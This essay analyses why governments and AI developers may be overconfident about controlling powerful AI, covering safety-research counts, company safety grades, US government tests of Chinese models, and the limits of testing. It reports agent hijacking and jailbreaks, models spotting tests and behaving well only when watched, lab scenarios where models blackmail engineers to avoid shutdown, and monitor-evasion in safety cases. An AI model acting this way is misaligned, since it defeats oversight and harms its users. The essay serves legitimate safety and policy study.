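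In a hypothetical case, ten developers could each build a very powerful system, with a true risk of losing control of 30% for each. Their estimates of the risk are unbiased but have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall between 20% and 40%. The average of all ten would usually be within about three points of the true risk. But the most optimistic developer, which is also the most likely to go ahead, will on average estimate the risk at about 15%, half the true figure.

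Suppose also that a developer goes ahead if it thinks the risk is below 20%. Any one developer then has about a 16% chance of making this mistake, so the chance that at least one of N developers makes it is 1 − 0.84^N.

| Number of developers | Average estimate of the most optimistic | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 18% | 58% |
| 10 | 15% | 82% |
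| 20 | 11% | 97% |

The leading developer in this example is too confident in its own safety, and it may also be too confident that it is safer than its competitors. If it judges them without bias, it will put their risk at about 30% and its own at about 15%, and so believe it is twice as safe as anyone else. But if it is optimistic because it thinks alignment is easy for everybody, it will underestimate its competitors' risk too and won't see itself as safer.

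The example exaggerates how far off the most optimistic developer is likely to be. Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of their errors is shared by all ten, the most optimistic estimate will average about 19% instead of 15%. The shared error can make overconfidence better or worse, because all ten may be too optimistic at once.

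Selection for optimism works mainly within countries, because the effect is modest with only two governments making decisions. Each government hears most about AI from its leading companies, which are the ones that decided the risk was worth taking. The online text *Overconfidence* describes experiments on starting businesses in which too few people entered markets that looked difficult. If the same is true of frontier AI, some of the more doubtful developers never started, and nobody in government is asking for their estimates.

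A sensible developer can correct for all this. Bostrom and colleagues advise people in this position to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one example, two people should each act only if the benefit they estimate is at least about half the typical error in their estimates. With four people, it should be at least as large as the typical error. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* note that people can also learn from what the others do. That is harder in a race, because a competitor that waits may have seen a danger but may just as easily have run out of chips, and the leader will prefer to believe the second explanation.

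Deferring to the cautious has costs too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, stresses Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Sometimes the person who went ahead alone was right. The argument for conforming is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible.

### How warnings weaken on the way up

A government's confidence also depends on the information that reaches it. An engineer who doubts a model's safety usually tells a manager, who tells an executive, who may eventually tell an official. At each step the message gets shorter, and the person passing it on has reasons to make it less alarming.

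Suppose an engineer writes, "The model behaves well in our tests, but it can often tell that it's being tested, so I'd put the risk of losing control at 30%." The manager reports good test results, with some uncertainty about how far they apply. The executive tells a ministry official that the model passed and the remaining risk is remote. None of them has lied. If each of three people lowered the engineer's figure by only a fifth, the official would hear a figure of about 15%.

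Vague words make overconfidence easier. When the officials in Friedman's study said a statement had a "remote chance" of being true, it was true 12% of the time. A 12% risk of losing control of a very powerful system would alarm most people who heard the number.

Jervis describes how such messages can be misunderstood even when everyone wants them to be understood. On November 27, 1941, Washington warned General Short at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. His superiors also wrongly believed that he had seen intercepted Japanese messages that would have made the warning's meaning clear. An engineer who has spent months watching a model misbehave may similarly warn of "unexpected behaviour" without realising that an official could take it to mean a rude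 answer.

People's jobs also shape how they interpret the same facts. In an experiment Jervis cites, executives from sales, accounting and production received identical information about a company and had to recommend what was best for the whole firm. Their answers largely reflected their own departments' concerns. An executive responsible for a launch date may likewise read a safety report mainly for how it affects that date.

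This evidence is suggestive at best. Short's warning came down from the capital, whereas a safety warning has to go up, and neither case involved an AI laboratory. The events of September 2026 don't fit the pattern well either. The heads of the leading American companies gave the warning themselves, publicly and in strong language, but it had little effect on the White House. Vance wondered what the companies stood to gain. Officials can discount a warning even when nobody has softened it, particularly if it comes from someone with a commercial interest.

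### From individuals to states

Nearly all of these experiments tested individuals, so their results may not apply to states. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a paper that models overconfidence in war, suggests that personal biases get worse in groups, organisations and states. Friedman is less sure, noting that discussion can correct individual errors when a group's members hold different views, but can push everyone towards a more extreme position when they already agree. A national security staff that has spent years thinking about how to beat China seems more likely to become more extreme than to correct its errors.

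Professional analysts aren't always overconfident. Friedman describes an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East, which found that the analysts were too cautious. They made those forecasts as part of their jobs, while Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly and from intuition. A government that had its analysts estimate the risk of losing control carefully, and later checked their record, might avoid much of the bias. But checking the record requires many similar cases with known outcomes, and there are none yet for systems far more capable than today's.

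There is even less evidence about China. Friedman says he can't tell whether his results apply to Chinese officials, and both driving surveys covered only Western drivers. Swedes were also much more modest about their skill than Americans, so overplacement may not be equally strong everywhere.

A brief warning can reduce some overconfidence. Friedman gave a random group of officials a text, which took about two minutes to read, explaining that earlier participants had been much too sure of themselves. Their average error score (lower is better) was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who hadn't read it. Both groups still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.250.

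## Whether national shares of safety research show who is better at alignment

To judge whether its country is better at alignment than a rival, a government could look for firmer evidence than its officials' intuitions. Several organisations count AI safety papers by country, grade AI companies on their safety practices, or test American and Chinese models against each other. The United States mostly comes out ahead, so an American official could cite all three kinds of figures. Whether these figures justify confidence that the United States is better at alignment depends on what they measure.

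### Counts of safety papers

The main counts by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University. Its newest edition, released in 2026, covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. According to its *AI safety* page, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety papers in those years and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. The earlier figures in the table come from the observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of each year's papers.

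| Years covered | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The American share has nearly halved, but some of the decline may come from changes to the data. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the observatory explains that it corrected many authors' affiliations, which lowered some counts, and dropped a source that had supplied about 7% of its publications.

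Growth within a single edition is a safer guide. Between 2019 and 2024, American output rose 66% and Chinese output rose 365%. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 safety papers in 2024 and China about 2,100. The 21% and 12% figures are averages over six years, and the American lead may well have disappeared since.

The United States does better when safety papers are measured as a share of each country's AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 459,932 Chinese AI papers of all kinds for the same years and 261,681 American ones. Safety therefore makes up about 4.5% of American AI papers and 1.5% of Chinese ones. For 2017 to 2021 the figures were 5% and 1%, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

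The observatory's staff labelled 2,806 papers as relevant to safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts, then trained a program to sort the rest. On papers that people had labelled, the program found 80% of the safety papers, and 73% of the papers it picked were about safety, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* of its data. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the totals, and they don't change the national shares if they are equally common in both countries' papers. People also found the sorting hard, and two readers agreed on only 75% of the 256 papers that were labelled a second time.

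The missing Chinese-language papers are a bigger problem, because they affect only China's count. Chinese policies have made such papers hard to obtain, so the observatory leaves out anything without an English title or abstract. In the documentation for its Research Almanac, it also warns against using the counts alone to decide which country is ahead, which is how a confident American official would want to use them.

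### Surveys from inside China

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, counted only technical papers on the safety of frontier AI. It found nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, and eleven research groups had written a substantial portion of them. The observatory's much broader search finds an average of 94 Chinese safety papers a month for 2019 to 2024, so most of those are probably not the kind of work Concordia AI was looking for.

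Concordia AI judged that the quality and relevance of Chinese research had improved substantially. It has an interest in saying so, since it works to make safety a respectable subject in China, but it also publishes bad news. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its indices of frontier AI risk had risen severalfold.

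An earlier issue, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, described a report from a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank. The think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it considered an escape unlikely in the near term. If the laboratories share that view, they will probably work less on the problem. The view may already be changing. By September 2026, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, and in October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department.

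### Grades for companies

Keeping control of a frontier model depends more on the company that trains it than on a country's universities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine such companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence until June 2026 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The area most relevant to loss of control is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for very powerful AI, internal monitoring and technical safety research.

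| Company | Parent company's country | Overall grade and score | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | No |
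| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But these averages matter less than they seem to, because a single laboratory can cause a catastrophe. xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, and if it lost control of a powerful system, Anthropic's better grade would not help anyone. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global rather than regional problem.

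The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. The indicators included answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which makes some of China's strongest models, and only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in China.

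The experts credited the Chinese companies' marks largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies themselves. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it matters less to a foreign government, because a laboratory that takes precautions only because the law requires them is no more dangerous than one that takes the same precautions by choice. Meanwhile, according to the Future of Life Institute, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits.

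### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tests the models themselves. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away their users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

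Later results were more mixed. CAISI published results on the capability, censorship and downloads of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, none of which measures control. A less capable model may even be easier to control.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable to a Chinese developer. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI designed new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the request had no stated criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI also found that the model's safeguards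 did not stop it from attempting hacking attacks.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their companies' services, with any extra filters switched on. It warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is reasonable for a business that wants to download a Chinese model, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards anyway. But the comparison is weaker evidence of how well Z.ai controls a new model inside the company before release.

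CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the results of its evaluations. The White House directed it in its Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek report made clear that "American AI dominates". In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In July CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models. If that pattern continues, the public will learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

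A tester with a stake in the outcome can still be right, and CAISI did publish GLM-5.2's good results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* uses CAISI's work less carefully. It cites the agency's reports and describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak", which doesn't fit the hijacking results for GLM-5.2. It also calls for Washington to take direct action to degrade China's AI developers.

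Chinese commentators tend to attack the motive for such work. *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (文化纵横, 2026) is a Chinese journal's translation of an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI. The journal's introduction called the report a product of confrontational thinking and said that the supposed threats ultimately served to lobby for holding China back. The introduction was responding to the think tank, not to CAISI, and didn't dispute any test result. Some warnings come from China. The Chinese think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

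Even if all these results are correct, they mostly concern misuse. A hijacked agent comes closer to a loss of control, because it acts against its user's wishes, but it is following another person's instructions and the user can normally shut it down.

In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, these evaluations can also miss something important in American models, which makes those models' good scores less reassuring.

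### From publishing more to controlling better

Even if Americans publish more safety research, it takes several further assumptions, most of them weak, to conclude that American laboratories will keep control of their AI and Chinese ones may not.

The official has to assume that the papers are about control. The observatory defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects, and says in a note that it made this definition broad on purpose. The definition covers work on bias, on explaining a system's decisions, and on coping with poor data. A paper on making a medical scanner work reliably with blurry images could count, though it would be little help in controlling a system that copies itself to another machine.

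*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a stricter definition to sort 55,794 papers from three leading conferences between 2019 and 2026. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety papers, and the share had reached 8.3% by 2026. But only 96, fewer than two in every thousand papers sorted, were mainly about monitoring AI systems, detecting their deception, or keeping them from doing harm even if their aims are bad. Much safety research appears outside conferences, so these counts understate the total. The study doesn't divide the papers by country, so it doesn't show which country leads in the work most relevant to loss of control.

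The argument also depends on published research being a fair sample of all research. The observatory's ranking of companies by number of safety papers shows that this assumption can be misleading. IBM has 241 papers and Baidu, in tenth place, has 76. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten. By this measure IBM has done at least three times as much safety research as Anthropic, but few people would conclude from this that IBM is better able to control a superintelligence. The observatory says it cannot tell how much military and commercial research is hidden, or how including it would change its findings.

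The number of safety papers a country publishes measures its effort better than its success. Ten papers on methods that stop working in more capable models would raise the total more than a single paper that solved the problem. The United States may publish more about misbehaving models partly because it has the most capable models to study, just as countries with many earthquakes do a lot of earthquake research.

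Publishing a method also gives it to the rival. A laboratory in Hangzhou can read a paper from Stanford on the day it appears. Scientists from the two countries also set research priorities together. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a joint report on safety research, lists a steering committee that includes Stuart Russell and Dawn Song from Berkeley and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua. If published research keeps AI under control, American publications make Chinese AI safer too. Unpublished know-how would give a country more of an advantage, but nobody outside the companies can count it.

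Experience in safety research may still give a country an advantage, because reading a method is easier than applying it well. Sheehan writes that technical research on frontier safety is long established in the United States and newer in China, so American laboratories may have more people who know which methods work in practice. But he describes the American lead in tests and safeguards as "far from guaranteed", and thinks future breakthroughs may just as well come from China.

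Finally, a country that does more safety research than its rival may still not have done enough to control its own AI. Suppose controlling a powerful system requires solving ten problems, and one country has solved four while its rival has solved two. The first country is right to think it is ahead, but neither can control the system. A larger share of research is therefore at most evidence that a country is ahead. It can't show whether existing methods are good enough for that country to be confident of controlling its AI.

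### Leading in share while falling behind

A country's share of safety research can rise even while its safety work falls further behind its work on making AI more capable. In this invented example, a unit is a fixed amount of research effort.

| | Safety work | Capability work | Share of the two countries' safety work | Safety work per 100 units of capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, at the start | 300 | 3,000 | 60% | 10 |
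| Country B, at the start | 200 | 2,000 | 40% | 10 |
| Country A, five years later | 900 | 18,000 | 75% | 5 |
| Country B, five years later | 300 | 3,000 | 25% | 10 |

After five years, Country A has tripled its safety work but increased its capability work sixfold. It now does half as much safety work per unit of capability work as it did before, and half as much as Country B does. But it does three quarters of the total safety work, so its officials could still truthfully say that it leads the world in safety work and is extending its lead.

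Safety makes up 4.5% of American AI papers, about three times China's share, so the real paper counts don't put the United States in Country A's position. But papers are a poor measure of capability work, because the leading American companies do much of theirs in private. If that hidden work were twice as large as all American AI papers, and the companies did no hidden safety work, the American share would fall to 1.5%, about the same as China's. This is an extreme assumption, and China has hidden work too. Still, hidden work could change the ratio so much that the published papers are weak evidence of how the two countries' safety shares compare.

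### What the figures support, and what would be better

An official could reasonably conclude from this evidence that Anthropic is somewhat less likely than DeepSeek to release a model that criminals can easily abuse. The official could also reasonably expect the three top-graded American companies to have more people working on loss of control than most Chinese companies. But the figures fall far short of justifying the confident state's estimates in the earlier worked example, which were 5% for its own laboratories and 40% for its rival's. They also show an advantage for particular companies more than for countries, and most of them are snapshots from a period when Chinese safety work was growing quickly.

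Better evidence would come from testing whether each country's models stop when told to, try to avoid being monitored, or deliberately do badly in tests. Testers would need to run the models under the same conditions, ideally in teams from both countries. China already has testers, including CAICT, a government research institute that invited Chinese companies to register for a new round of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If CAISI and CAICT each tested the same American and Chinese models and got the same results, neither government could easily dismiss them.

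Records of real failures would also help, if they were adjusted for how much of its agents' work each company checks. Suppose one company checks a tenth of the work and finds ten cases of disobedience, while another checks a hundredth and finds two. The second company reports fewer cases, but if the samples are typical, it has about 200 in total and the first has about 100. A government that compared only the reported numbers would wrongly judge the second company safer.

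It would also be useful to know how each company divides its staff and computing power between safety and capability, and whether it has ever delayed a profitable model because it doubted it could control it. Companies rarely publish such details, but officials can learn something by talking to each other. Sheehan thinks dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards, even if nobody takes its promises on trust. Most of this evidence is available only if the rival agrees to share it. A government that refuses to cooperate because it thinks its own laboratories are safer therefore gives up its best chance of finding out whether they are.

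## When confidence in controlling one's own AI would be justified

Confidence in a dangerous technology isn't always a mistake. Airlines are confident that their planes will land safely, and they have good grounds for it. If a government had equally good grounds for trusting its AI laboratories, it could reasonably ask why it should accept limits meant for careless developers. Whether it could have such grounds depends on which of these beliefs it wants to justify:

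- A developer knows that its own system will stay under control.
- A developer knows that its system is safer than a rival's.
- An official who relies on the developer's word knows one of these things.

An official can't learn from a developer what the developer doesn't know, so the developer's own knowledge comes first.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert judgement. Klein admired the intuition of fire commanders and nurses, while Kahneman had learned to distrust his own when assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

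Kahneman and Klein compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and largely agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to give real signs of what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a guess was right. Stock prices give almost no usable warning, so someone can trade for thirty years and sound experienced without becoming much better at predicting them. An expert's feeling of certainty is a poor guide, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgement feel the same. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

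Training changes frontier AI models predictably enough for companies to build useful products, but developers understand much less about how it shapes a model's aims. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make unwanted traits more common, a question that has so far been argued mostly in qualitative terms. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), based on work at Google DeepMind, reports that a model often keeps an unwanted behaviour even after developers remove examples of it from the training data. Researchers still don't know exactly which features of the remaining data cause this.

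Developers get excellent feedback on everyday faults. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its user complains within the hour, and the developer can correct the next version. Nobody has had feedback on controlling a system far more capable than today's, because no such system exists. The first serious failure to control one might also leave no chance to correct anything.

Kahneman and Klein would call a developer's skill fractionated, meaning strong at some tasks in a job and weak at others. One of their examples is auditors, who may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a developer may be very good at making a model helpful but unable to tell whether a stronger model would resist being shut down. Success at the familiar task can make people feel qualified for the other when they are not.

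Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. Many of them did fall ill, because he didn't wash his hands between patients. A developer could be similarly fooled if its training taught a model to please whoever grades it. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, worries that training rewards high scores and models are learning to get them without being helpful.

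All this concerns intuition, and a developer doesn't have to rely on intuition when it can run tests.

### What tests can prove

Suppose a system misbehaves in some fraction p of its tasks. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see n clean trials can ask how large p could be before a record that good became unlikely, say less than a 5% chance. The answer is approximately:

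p = 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but testers can't establish that from the trials alone.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that testers can't rule out | Failures this allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
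| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is fine for many purposes, but it is much less reassuring if each failure is an attempt to escape that might succeed. Given 1,000 opportunities, a system with this failure rate has a 63% chance of making at least one attempt.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write 30 versions of each of 100 scenarios, they can run 3,000 trials. But a system that handles one version of a scenario well will probably handle the other 29 well too. In the worst case, the testers learn only as much as they would from 100 trials, and can't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

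Most important, the trials have to resemble real use. A car that brakes perfectly 3,000 times on a dry road may still skid on ice. With AI, the resemblance weakens as systems improve. Each new model is a different system, so a clean record for last year's model counts only to the extent that the new one is like it. Older, weaker models may also have passed only because they lacked the ability to fail, since a model that can't break out of a sealed test computer will stay inside it whatever its aims are.

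*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could really succeed in going rogue. These situations matter most for loss of control, but testers can't responsibly create them, for example by giving a model real control of a power grid to see what it does. Testers have to imitate them instead, and a capable system may notice the imitation.

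*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. Suppose a system recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it treats the situation as real, so the failure rate that testers can't rule out rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognised every test, even 3 million clean trials wouldn't show how it behaves in real use, because the results would be the same whether or not it behaved well there.

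Other engineers get around the limits of testing by understanding what they build. They don't need to load 3,000 copies of a bridge with lorries, because they can calculate how much weight the steel will bear. For AI, the nearest equivalent is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, but Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year it has turned to research that could help with safety now or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The new work may catch more problems than the old would have, but a government can't yet base its trust in a model on a calculation, as it can with a bridge.

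### The case for confidence

Alignment has to hold in situations that training didn't cover, so the best evidence of success is training that carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence from Anthropic. The researchers were trying to correct a fault seen in models from several companies. In invented scenarios, these models sometimes did something plainly wrong to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

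They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

Then they tried examples that hardly resembled the test, in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice and the AI itself has nothing to gain. This worked as well as the best earlier training with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail. Gains of this kind lasted through later rounds of training. Anthropic has used these methods in every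 Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail test and similar tests.

AI may also speed up this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten common faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. If alignment research can go this fast, a developer could reasonably expect to correct many faults soon after finding them. But the developer would have to find and measure them first, and all ten faults in this study already had public tests.

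A developer can also combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a coding agent, the argument might be that the agent rarely tries anything forbidden and that a monitor stops most of the attempts. If the agent makes an attempt in one task out of 1,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, an attempt succeeds in only one task in 100,000. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure and the second with about 300, whereas testing the combined rate directly would take about 300,000. A good safety case also states its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. The obvious one to challenge here is that the two failures are independent. If the agent misbehaves only when the monitor is going to miss it, the monitor stops nothing, and the true rate is one in 1,000.

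Finally, people have long given models an enormous number of everyday tasks, and nobody has yet lost control of one with catastrophic results. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned". This record is good evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. But ordinary work seldom gives a model a chance to do great harm, and nobody looks closely at most of the results.

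### The case against

Hubinger was nevertheless very worried about future models. In December 2026, seven months after the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, its researcher Lindsey acknowledged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because Kutasov and colleagues also found training that failed to carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without removing much of it. A developer that trained a model on its own tests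 would be looking at results that its training had produced. Developers find out whether a kind of training carries over by trying it.

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the methods will keep working as models improve. They write that their audits are "not yet sufficient to rule out" cases in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. They also point out that today's models aren't capable enough for a fault like blackmail to be catastrophic, so the good record so far comes from a period when the consequences of failure were limited.

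Knowing about a fault doesn't always prevent it from causing harm either. Claude models broke into outside computer systems in 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described that fault in public.

Christiano gave the bleakest assessment. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He previously led alignment research at OpenAI and then worked on AI safety for the US government. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary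 person could stop the US military.

In an interview a few days later, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) also reports his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several weak approaches might do better together. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working, and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But their failures may well be related, since a system clever enough to defeat one might defeat them all.

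Surveys show that many other researchers are worried too, though the largest one is already old. Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Of those who estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at least half put it at 10% or more.

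Kahneman and Klein's conditions count against these forecasts too. Nobody has had practice at predicting AI takeovers, so Christiano's 10% isn't expert knowledge in the way a fire commander's hunch is. But to be justified in its confidence, a government still needs some positive reason to believe that the risk is low, and specialists with access to the best evidence disagree about whether it is.

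Monitoring is also getting harder for the systems that need it most. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, and that oversight of them is weakening.

At the end of 2026, a developer can be justifiably confident that a particular model will behave well in ordinary use and that it can correct many of the faults it knows about, but it can't be as confident about systems much more capable than today's. In the earlier worked example, the confident state put its risk of losing control of a very powerful system at 5% and the doubtful state put its own at 30%, and no available evidence could settle which was right.

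### Knowing that one's system is safer than a rival's

A comparison is sometimes easier to justify than an absolute estimate. Someone who doesn't know how likely a crash is can still know that a car is safer with good brakes than without them. Similarly, if two laboratories trained similar models by similar methods and only one hired outsiders to look for faults, that laboratory would probably be safer, however hard alignment turned out to be.

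But a developer would have to know what its rival does, and most of that happens in private. An American laboratory can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but it learns much less about the models the Chinese company hasn't released, or about who monitors them. Knowing the rival's published methods isn't enough either, because an American and a Chinese laboratory could follow the same methods and get quite different models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results from the same techniques because of undocumented details. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models can go through identical alignment training and still end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of good behaviour.

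Clean test results don't show which side's system is safer. If both systems pass 3,000 trials without a failure, each probably fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, but one could still fail a hundred times as often as the other. To tell a system that fails once in 5,000 tasks from one that fails once in 10,000, testers would need about 120,000 trials of each. They would then expect about 24 failures from one and 12 from the other, which is barely enough to rule out luck.

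### Taking the developer's word

Officials are in a weaker position than developers because they seldom see the evidence themselves. People can learn a lot from testimony, and most passengers trust aircraft they have never inspected. But those passengers have the benefit of inspectors who don't work for the airline and a long public record of crashes and their causes.

An official who took developers at their word might end up less confident. Anthropic's researchers have written that they can't rule out catastrophic behaviour. As with officials' own statements, such an admission deserves more weight than a reassurance. An official who remains certain that American laboratories have AI under control must therefore be relying on some other source, perhaps a briefing that left out this admission.

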